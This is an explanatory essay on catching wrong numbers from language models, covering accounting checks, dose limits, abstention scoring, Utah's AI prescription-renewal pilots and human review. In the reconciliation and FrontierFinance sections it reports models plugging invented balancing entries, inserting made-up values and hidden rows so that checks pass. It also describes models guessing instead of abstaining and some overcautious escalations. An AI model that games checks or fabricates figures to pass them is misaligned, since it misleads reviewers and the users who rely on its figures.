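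Even a crude range check can catch mistakes that language models miss. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), 20 models reviewed a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors, and many missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. A rule flagging prices below 400 would have caught it. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors, so better models may not need such a check.

A range check also needs a rule for what happens when a number is out of range. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes an insulin system in which the language model proposes doses but cannot control the pump. If a dose would leave too much active insulin in the body, a separate program cuts it to the largest amount allowed. If blood sugar is already low and falling quickly, the program cancels the dose.

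Reducing an excessive dose to the maximum limits the harm but can hide the mistake. Suppose the child should have had 10 mg per kilogram, or 3.7 mL, and the model wrote 37 mL. Reducing that to the maximum gives 5.6 mL, which is about 50% too much but no longer looks unusual. If the dose can wait a few minutes, it's safer to reject the number and find out why it was wrong.

### Totals and sources

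Reconciliation checks suit accounts, where many figures depend on one another. Suppose a company has revenue of 4,210, costs of 3,150 and income of 1,060, all in millions of dollars. If a model reports income of 1,160, the unit is still right, and few range checks would flag a profit margin of 28% instead of 25%. Subtracting costs from revenue reveals the error, because the result is 100 million dollars less than the reported income.

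Now suppose the model also reports costs of 3,050. The figures add up, but two of the three are wrong. Comparing income with the cash flow statement might expose the error, unless the model also wrote the income figure in that statement. The reliable test is to check each number against the company's filing, including its row, period and scale. Confirming that the number appears somewhere in the document isn't enough, as Nandula's quotation checker showed.

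A program that checks totals must allow for rounding. With three figures in whole millions, rounding alone can make the sum wrong by 1, so a difference of 1 should pass. A wider tolerance can let real errors pass. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a program that compares the claims in research papers with recorded results. Its checks found every altered value when the tolerance was no more than half a unit in the last displayed digit. When the tolerance was a full unit, 12 of the 18 values that were off by a full unit passed.

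With a suitable tolerance, the checker found all 553 planted errors. Language models given the same evidence found 61.8%, or 57.7% when they also had a calculator. The checker presumably found every error because its rules covered every kind that was planted. The errors came from only two papers and a small engineering program.

Two records can also agree because both leave out the same thing. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) set models tasks from the monthly accounts of invented companies. In one, Muse Spark 1.1 had to compare a law firm's list of costs paid on behalf of clients with the matching account in the general ledger. Both came to $0.00, and the model reported that they reconciled. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as ordinary expenses instead of in that account. The model took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting.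 It had found the bills but had not opened the document that explained how to treat them.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the marking criteria on the 61 reconciliation tasks. The researchers chose tasks that earlier leading models did badly on, so everyday bookkeeping should be easier.

Checks catch more errors when they are combined. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), a model extracted the settings of a vibration test from documents, and a fixed program used them to predict how the satellite would respond. The researchers planted errors to test the checks between the two stages. Unit and physics checks found errors of scale, a quotation check found values that weren't in the text, and a comparison with measurements found values that contradicted what the engineers had done. No single check stopped every planted error. The few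 extraction errors that remained were mostly plausible values.

The researchers also tried having one model judge another's work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found most of Qwen-plus's errors, but Qwen-plus found none of DeepSeek's and raised many false alarms. They therefore had both models extract the values separately and used a program to compare the results.

The share of wrong answers that automatic checks can catch varies widely between models. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program checked intermediate claims while models were still reasoning. Depending on the model, it found a violation in 22% to 72% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong.

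### Making the books balance

A model that has been told about a reconciliation check can pass it without finding the mistake. In the earlier example, the company had revenue of 4,210 and costs of 3,150. If a program reports that the model's income figure of 1,160 is 100 too high, the model could correct it, or it could add a line for "other income" of 100 to make the sum work. Accountants call an entry that exists only to remove a difference a plug. If no document supports the 100, the check has encouraged a numerical fabrication.

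In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of feedback affects models. They gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses and asked for the accounting entries and a final balance sheet. In about a third of the 710 bundles, the documents contradicted each other, and the correct response was to name the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

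The models often made the right entries but added them up wrongly. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheet was correct for 6.7% of the consistent bundles, but when a program calculated the balance sheet from the model's entries, 47.3% were correct. On a smaller set, the researchers then gave three models the program's calculation of how far each section of their balance sheet was from the total implied by their entries, and let them revise once.

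The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the share of contradictory document bundles that the models identified fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. There were only 23 such bundles, and the drop for Gemini could be chance. Tumpati and colleagues explain that a model that missed a contradiction at first received a list of differences to remove, which pushed it towards reconciling the accounts instead of questioning the documents. The experiment did not count invented entries, so it shows the pressure to make accounts agree but not how often models respond by inventing entries.

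Much of that feedback was unnecessary, because when the entries are right and only the addition is wrong, the program has already calculated the correct balance sheet and can use it without rerunning the model.

Requiring a document reference for every entry makes it harder to hide a figure invented to make the totals balance, but the checking program has to open the document. Among Gemini's entries with the right accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points. A useful check would compare the amount, date and company name in the cited document with the entry. The model also needs to be able to report a difference it can't explain, such as "100 unexplained", without this being counted as an error.

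When a check fails, it is better to send the model the source text than the size of the difference. In the satellite study, if a quotation didn't match the document, the researchers asked the same model again with only the relevant passage. This corrected the one wrong configuration.

An error that gets through one month's checks can affect every later month, because each month starts from the previous month's closing balances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports a test by the research company Penrose, in which models kept the books of a real software company for a year. The strongest models' balances were usually within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Those models are now more than a year old.

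### False alarms and ignored alerts

A check only helps if people act on it. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff could override the pumps' soft limits but not their hard limits. The pumps also alerted staff when someone changed the rate by more than a set percentage in one step.

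| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | not possible |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

Staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since nurses often change a rate deliberately as a patient responds. The study included no information about individual patients, so we can't tell the sensible overrides from the careless ones.

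Hard limits accounted for 68% of the cases that the study counted as reprogramming after an alert. The study counted every hard-limit alert as a reprogramming, so the figure partly reflects that definition and is weaker evidence for hard limits. Staff could avoid the limits by running the pump in a basic mode, as they did for about 4% of infusions. Employees of Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, wrote the study.

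Hospital prescribing software can also produce warnings that are correct but irrelevant to the patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, examined a rule-based system at a German hospital that showed 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists reviewed 647 alerts, mainly those the system had marked as severe. They judged 535 to be factually correct, but only 105 to be relevant to the patient. For example, two drugs that can both raise potassium may trigger a correct warning that is irrelevant to a patient whose potassium is normal.

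Some false alarms occurred because the software ignored quantities. It gave 28 warnings about combining products that contain very little potassium with drugs that can raise potassium levels. A rule that checked the amount of potassium could have avoided these. Most alerts concerned drug interactions or kidney function, so the figures describe prescribing alerts in general, not just alerts about dose limits.

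The absence of an alert was also weak evidence that a patient's treatment needed no change. The pharmacists recommended 244 changes, and 158 of them were unrelated to any alert.

Frequent false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the ones that matter, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review, describes a study that found 1.3 harmful drug events for every 100 dose alerts that staff overrode with good reason, and 5.0 for every 100 that they overrode without good reason.

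High override rates are not inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 alerts in Saudi Arabia, where warnings about the maximum single dose were among the most common. Doctors overrode only 22% to 29% of the alerts, depending on the type of visit. Accepting an alert doesn't prove that it was right, but these doctors were evidently still reading them.

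Having a specialist sort the alerts first can reduce the burden. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* describes an older program called DoseChecker, which flagged 2,859 of 28,528 orders for drugs that leave the body through the kidneys or can damage them. Pharmacists raised 1,163 of the flagged orders with doctors, who changed the dose in 868 (75%).

Another approach makes overriding more deliberate. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes children's prescribing software in which anyone who enters a dose outside every permitted range has to type it again. This works well against typing errors, because few people make the same slip twice. It would do much less against a wrong number from a model, since a doctor copying 56 mL from the screen will copy it correctly both times.

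Accounting rules can produce even more false alarms. In *AuditCopilot* (2025), a standard set of auditors' rules found all 50 suspicious entries in an artificial ledger but also flagged 942 of the 4,950 normal ones, so only about one flag in 20 was correct. A small language model, Mistral 8B, found 48 of the suspicious entries and raised 12 false alarms, but it also received scores from a statistical detector, so the result wasn't due to the model alone. A larger Mistral model raised 711 false alarms on the same ledger.

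An organisation can estimate its false alarm rate by running a proposed check on past figures that people have confirmed. A limit that flags hundreds of correct doses or invoices needs adjusting before use. Hard limits are best kept for values that can never be right, such as a negative weight or a dose many times the maximum. For unusual values that are sometimes correct, a soft limit should show the input that caused the alert, so a nurse who sees "strength used: 120 mg per 5 mL" can compare it with the bottle.

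## Deciding when the model should give no number

A system that rejects a number after a failed check still has to return something. Often it should abstain, which means declining to give a number or asking for missing information first. Models abstain less often than they should, and the way developers test them may be part of the reason.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a test asks for the birthday of someone the model has no information about. A random guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers compare models by such scores and tune them to do well, which favors models that guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3,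 an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, marks on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Letting the model search documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores at least as well as no answer when the search finds nothing.

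*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower in the table because it abstained, not because its recall was weaker.

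Arithmetic shows that guessing maximises this kind of score, but it is less certain how much of models' actual guessing comes from the scoring. Neither paper measures this, and the fine-tuning study described earlier suggests another cause, which is training examples that always contain figures. Some facts also appear too rarely for a model to learn. Under simplified assumptions, the researchers prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, asking for a small company's capital spending in one quarter is riskier than asking for a famous company's yearly revenue.

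### How sure the model has to be

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the tester requires. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2), and 9 when t is 0.9.

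For a drug dose, a tester might set t at 0.99, which makes the penalty 99. A model that is right 90% of the time then expects

0.9 − 0.1 × 99 = −9

points per answer, and would do better to stay silent. A model that is right 99.5% of the time expects about +0.5.

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess in a quiz and hold back when a mistake would be serious. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions. They report that the models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough, and all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right.

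An instruction such as "answer only if you are 99% sure" gives little protection by itself, but it is useful for auditing a model. The tester asks the same questions with several confidence thresholds and checks whether the model's accuracy on the questions it answers stays above each threshold.

### What one penalty leaves out

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this rule treats every wrong answer alike, even though an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. For quantities, the size and direction of the error matter as much as its probability.

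Suppose a right dose is worth 1 point, a dose 5% too high costs 2 points and a tenfold overdose costs 1,000. One model is right 98% of the time, and its errors are always 5% too high. Its expected value is

0.98 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.94

Another model is right 99.8% of the time, but its errors are always tenfold. Its expected value is

0.998 − 0.002 × 1,000 = −1.0

A threshold of 0.99 would block answers from the useful model and allow answers from the dangerous one. The penalties used here are invented, and someone who knows the drug would have to supply real ones. A range check that blocked every tenfold error would raise the second model's value to 0.998, which is a good reason to add the check before choosing a threshold.

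### Missing inputs and stated confidence

A confidence threshold is useful only if the system can estimate how likely a particular answer is to be right. Handling missing information doesn't require that estimate. A program can check a list of required inputs, such as weight, age and creatinine for a kidney function calculation, and calculate only once every field has a value.

Checking a list of required inputs guarantees that no calculation runs with an empty field, but not that the values are right. A model that fills in 70 kg for a patient whose weight isn't in the note will pass the check. Requiring a quotation from the note for each value makes this harder, though the model could still quote a value from the wrong visit. The list can also be incomplete, and one for a correction dose of insulin that leaves out earlier injections would repeat the failure in the study of advice to parents.

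A strict list will also withhold some answers unnecessarily. In the earlier example of the HEART score for chest pain, the missing troponin result could change the patient's risk category, so the system has to ask for it. But a patient who already has 4 points without troponin will score 4 to 6 with it, which is always moderate risk. The system can try the lowest and highest possible values of the missing input and ask for it only if they lead to different decisions.

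When every input is present, a common approach is to ask the model how confident it is and withhold answers below a cut-off. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. But in DoseBench, the test of painkiller questions, stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers. A cut-off of 9 out of 10 would have let through the answer that approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once.

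Good calibration isn't enough either. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is perfectly calibrated because it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. A model can also be well calibrated across all questions while being overconfident about children's doses and underconfident about adults'.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Another method is to ask the model the same question more than once and withhold the number if the answers differ. How well this works depends on how the model's errors are distributed.

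Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on every question, and the other 30% is spread evenly over 30 different wrong numbers. Two answers to the same question will both be right 49% of the time and will share the same wrong number only 0.3% of the time, so about 99.4% of the answers that agree are right. Suppose instead that the model always gives the right number on 70% of questions, and on each of the others gives the same wrong number every time it is asked. Its accuracy is still 70%, but its answers always agree, so the check catches none of the wrong numbers, even if the model is asked ten times instead of twice.

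Real models fall in between. In the experiment with four models, Kalai and colleagues also generated two answers to each question and had the same model judge whether they were consistent. The system abstained if the answers were inconsistent. The table gives percentages calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point or two.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Wrong share of answers given, with check |
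|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 25 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 37 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, and far fewer right ones. At least one in eight of each model's remaining answers was still wrong, and most of these were errors that the model made twice. The percentages don't apply to doses or revenue figures, because the questions are about obscure facts and newer models may do better. But models probably repeat their errors in those areas too, since DoseBench also found them far more consistent than correct.

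When comparing numerical answers, the user also has to decide how close they must be to count as agreeing. Answers of 5.6 mL and 5.5 mL might count as the same dose, but two sets of shaft limits should match exactly. Comparing answers from different models, or from a model and a stored calculator, is more informative than asking one model repeatedly, because different sources are less likely to make the same mistake.

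### Thresholds set on past questions

Conformal methods use a statistical test on held-out data (questions with known answers that nobody used to build the system) instead of taking the model's confidence on trust. Each answer gets a score, such as the model's stated confidence or the share of ten repeated answers that agree, and the system gives a number only if the score reaches a threshold.

To choose the threshold, the tester runs the system on n held-out questions and counts k, the number on which it would give a wrong answer. Raising the threshold lowers k. The tester takes the lowest threshold for which

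(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable rate of wrong numbers. With 499 questions and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 4. If new questions come from the same mix as the held-out ones, the chance that the system gives a wrong number on the next question is then at most α, averaged over the possible samples of held-out questions. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. The tester can also decide what counts as wrong, for instance only doses above the maximum.

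The guarantee is narrower than it sounds:

- It covers all questions asked, not all numbers given. If the system answers only one question in ten, a 1% limit allows up to 10% of its numbers to be wrong.
- It is an average. If 5% of questions concern patients with kidney failure and the system gives wrong doses on 18% of those, they add only 0.9% to the overall rate.
- It lapses when the questions change. A threshold set on adults' doses guarantees nothing when a children's ward starts using the system.
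- Strict limits need a lot of data. For a limit of one in a thousand, the tester needs at least 999 questions, with no wrong number given on any of them.

A model that is consistently wrong causes a different problem. Suppose ten of the 499 held-out answers are wrong but have perfect agreement across repeats. No threshold can separate them from right answers that also have perfect agreement, so k can't fall to 4 unless the system refuses every question. The guarantee still holds, but the system is useless until someone finds a better score or fixes the errors. This is still better than an agreement check without held-out data, which would release all ten wrong answers without warning.

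### What abstention tests have found

AbstentionBench (2025) tests abstention with a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 of these questions, 44.7% of them unanswerable, and lists six reasons why a question may have no answer. The numerical examples in the table are illustrations, not questions from AbstentionBench.

| Reason | Numerical example |
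|---|---|
| Missing context | a dose for a child whose weight nobody has stated |
| Answer unknown to anyone | a company's revenue in 2030 |
| False premise | the size of a dividend that a company never paid |
| Matter of opinion | a fair price for a share |
| Ambiguous request | "operating profit" at a company that reports two versions |
| Outdated answer | a dose limit that a regulator has since changed |

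According to *EARS* (2026), AbstentionBench showed that even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that training models to reason made their abstention worse. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that abstention did not improve steadily with model size. Its own 3-billion-parameter model, which was trained for abstention, matched or beat much larger models on unanswerable questions. The training also rewarded the model for explaining why a question was unanswerable, which helps readers more than a bare refusal.

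These findings mostly concern older models, and the results depend heavily on the set-up. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never answered too early when it had a list of required inputs and could ask a simulated doctor for them. AbstentionBench also sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so it can't show whether a model holds back on a question that has an answer but is too hard for it, such as a long calculation without a calculator.

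Newer tests directly score whether models abstain when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions on 42 economically important topics to measure both what models recall and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, which sells benchmarking services. Scores from testing companies, consultancies and software vendors are good reasons to try a model, but they are not evidence that it will abstain on another organisation's documents.

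In finance, the most important case is a request for a figure that the document doesn't contain. AbstentionBench tests something similar, because it includes questions from SQuAD 2.0 about short passages that don't always contain the answer. A company's filing is much longer and has many related figures that a model could use instead. Suppose it gives capital spending for the whole group and revenue for each region, and an analyst asks for capital spending in Europe. The model should reply that the company doesn't disclose it. It might instead divide the group's spending in proportion to each region's revenue and report the result as a fact.

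An organisation can write unanswerable questions from its own filings. Deleting a row is the quickest way, but the model may detect the change because the remaining rows no longer add up to the total. *EARS* notes that artificially altered questions may also not resemble what users really ask. Some of the questions should therefore ask for figures that the organisation never published. The tester then reports how often the model gave a number that was not in the filings and how often it declined to give one that was.

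The model should also abstain in a fixed form. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* trained its model to write exactly "I don't know", so a program could count abstentions by matching the text. In a working system, a status field with values such as "answered", "input missing" and "not disclosed" lets other software detect abstentions and stops it from using a number that the model has qualified only in prose.

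### Refusing, asking and giving a range

An organisation also has to decide what the user gets instead of a number. The simplest policy is for the model to refuse a whole class of questions, such as anything about doses. This policy is easy to test and stops the model from giving a wrong dose. But the model also refuses people who only want to know the limit printed on the packet, and it never warns anyone against an overdose.

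Asking the user for missing information works well when one or two facts would settle the question. But the model has to recognise that something is missing, and the user may not know the answer or may guess. If someone estimates a 12 kg child's weight at 15 kg, a weight-based dose will be 25% too high. The reply should therefore repeat the inputs it used.

A range is helpful when every value in it leads to the same decision. If nobody knows how stiff the connections of the steel beam described earlier are, "between 0.61 and 3.05 mm" is a better answer than either number alone, and it is enough to show that the beam meets a limit of 13.9 mm. Both ends of that range come from a named formula, whereas a range that the model makes up to sound cautious is as much a fabrication as a single made-up figure. Ranges are also risky for doses, because a user in pain may take the top value.

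The remaining policy is to limit the task, so that the model never has to choose the number at all.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a 12-month pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions (Deseret News, 2026). State and federal law don't normally allow this. Utah waived the requirements, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it didn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

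The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms. Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug and it is on an agreed list. It may not start a new prescription or change a treatment. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, matches the name, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic network for prescription records. If it can't identify the patient, match the name or read the prescription, it has to say it can't help.

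The dose is grounded because it comes from a prescription that a clinician wrote. The model could still misread a label, but the Surescripts record should help catch the error. The design can't establish whether last year's dose is still right. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

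In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) largely accepts the board's medical point, noting that changes in kidney function or blood pressure, which a pharmacy record doesn't show, can affect whether a dose still suits a patient. But it recommends encouraging patients to share their medical records rather than requiring them to, partly because the list of about 190 drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring.

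The same memorandum undermines that reason, because it proposes tightening a list that was evidently less cautious than the argument requires. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or on the related drug clopidogrel, would need current laboratory results on file before a renewal, and patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first renewal. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. In effect, the proposals would add required inputs for the riskier drugs, including screening questions about bleeding, and a doctor would take over if the patient answered yes to any of them.

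Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and declined to in the other 28%. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. Doctors judged 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious, so at most about nine in every 100 requests went to a doctor unnecessarily. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. One of the company's founders said it could tune the system to approve more requests. That would lower the 31%, but anyone judging the change should also check whether the first reviewers' 9% disagreement rate rises.

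Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, is stricter. It covers only maintenance drugs for mental health, and the system must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with doctors over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would be well below both thresholds, though the two programmes may count agreement differently. By October 2026 there were four such pilots, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

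### When a refusal leads to a guess

Kalai and colleagues' rule gives abstention a score of zero, as if refusing did no harm, but it clearly can. Utah's memorandum argues that a patient who can't renew a prescription may stop taking the drug, and it cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every cause, including cost and forgetfulness, so it is little help in estimating how many deaths easier renewals would prevent.

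If abstaining costs c points and a wrong answer costs L, answering pays when

p > (L − c)/(1 + L)

With L at 99 and no cost for abstaining, the threshold is 99%. If abstaining costs 5 points, it falls to 94%.

The harm from refusing to give a number depends mostly on what users do next. Suppose a model's doses are right 90% of the time, and people who guess are right 70% of the time. If the model answers 100 people, 10 get a wrong dose. If it refuses, and 20 of them guess while the rest ask a pharmacist who gets it right, only 6 get a wrong dose. Refusing becomes worse than answering once more than a third of them guess. These numbers are invented, and the comparison ignores the size of the errors, but an organisation could find its own numbers by following up a sample of users whom the system refused to answer.

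A refusal that identifies the missing fact, gives the limit on the label and names someone to ask should lead users to guess less often than "I can't help with that". In Utah, pharmacists can supply an emergency refill of many drugs, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. A patient whose label the software can't read needs to know about this option, but the agreement requires only a technical support email address.

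## What human review catches and what has reached users

Most organisations have a person make the final check on a model's numbers. In Utah's first pilot, a doctor was still reviewing every prescription renewal in April 2026. A reviewer would easily catch a 180 mL dose of paracetamol for a small child. Errors are harder to catch when the number looks ordinary but is wrong for the particular patient or quarter, such as a kidney clearance of 60.6 or an operating margin of 10%.

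### Students checking GPT-5.1

In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) began by measuring how often GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, gets basic physics wrong. They gave it screenshots of multiple-choice questions and asked each one 100 times. It was right 76.3% of the time on 20 mechanics questions and 57.1% on 26 electricity and magnetism questions. Its errors were often consistent. It never answered three of the mechanics questions correctly, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so asking again would not have exposed the mistake.

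The researchers then showed four of the model's solutions to 38 engineering students, who judged whether each was correct and rated their own confidence.

| Question | Model's solution | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Mechanics 2 | right | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | right | 26 of 38 |

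The students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. (One sentence in the paper's results has this backwards, but the discussion is correct.) Deutsch and Oca conclude that students don't reliably detect the model's errors, which seems harsh when they caught 70 of the 76 wrong solutions.

The conditions were favourable for catching errors, though, because half of the solutions were wrong, the survey asked directly about correctness, and the students had taken courses in the subject. They also judged a choice between five options rather than a calculated quantity. The result is therefore weak evidence that they would notice a beam deflection of 0.61 mm that should be 3.05 mm.

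Most confidence ratings were high whether or not the student's judgement was correct, and several students who accepted a wrong solution were highly confident. Students who used AI more frequently did somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.36). Those who thought they were good at spotting hallucinations also did worse, though that correlation was weaker and could be due to chance. Both correlations are rough because each student answered only four questions, but they are a reason not to choose reviewers by how confident they feel.

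Wrongly rejecting good answers is also a problem. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its reviewer has the students' error rates. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer would catch 46 of the 50 wrong ones but also reject about 200 of the 950 right ones. Fewer than one rejection in five would be justified, and the reviewer may start approving answers without checking them carefully, much as nurses override most infusion pump alerts.

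### Doctors and business users

Doctors did much worse in a task closer to their daily work. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

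Those errors were factual mistakes and harmful omissions, not specifically wrong numbers. The task also differed from the students' in a way that probably matters, since the doctors' job was to answer patients and most of the drafts were fine. In a working system where one number in 100 is wrong, errors would be rarer still, and reviewers would have even less reason to expect one.

Seeing a suggestion first can also pull an expert towards it. A review article, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and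 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%.

People accept wrong answers partly through over-reliance and partly because they can't check them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. But those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Many of them evidently couldn't have answered the question alone, so they couldn't review the AI's answer either.

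Review can work well when the reviewer has something to compare the text with, such as a clinician's own memory of the conversation with the patient. According to *For the record*, a review article on software that drafts clinical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *For the record* also warns that omissions are harder to find, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

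Business users have the same difficulty with omissions. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight data analyses by an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. Every task included a warning that the model often made mistakes. Participants were paid $8, and the three best reviewers earned another $6. No flaw was obvious to everyone, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

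One task was to work out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model tested only $1,000, and five of the ten reviewers noticed. When Virk and Liu set out the model's method as a list of steps, eight out of nine reviewers noticed the same flaw in a new response. When they also listed two alternative methods beside each step, only four out of nine did. The groups are very small, but the first change is easy to make. The second result suggests that extra explanation can make a simple mistake harder to notice.

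### How long a proper check takes

Checking a whole financial model is slow even for experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), finance professionals graded spreadsheets that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had built for ten tasks, such as valuing a company or planning a takeover. Grading took more than 2.5 hours per task. The AI models had taken about an hour or less to do each task, compared with an average of 18.3 hours for human experts.

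The graders found invented values among valid results, and balance sheets that the models had made balance with implausible plugs (made-up balancing amounts). GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both often typed in fixed values where a formula belonged, which leaves a reviewer with no calculation to trace. One spreadsheet contained about 88 hidden rows in white text. The graders judged that two of GPT-5.4's ten spreadsheets, six of Opus 4.6's ten and one of the human experts' ten would be quicker to rebuild than to repair.

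Grading with a model saved time but gave scores that were too high. With only a rough marking guide, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the experts' scores. A detailed guide raised the correlation to 0.62, but the model still overrated the work. Newer models may build better spreadsheets, but the faults in them may also be harder to find.

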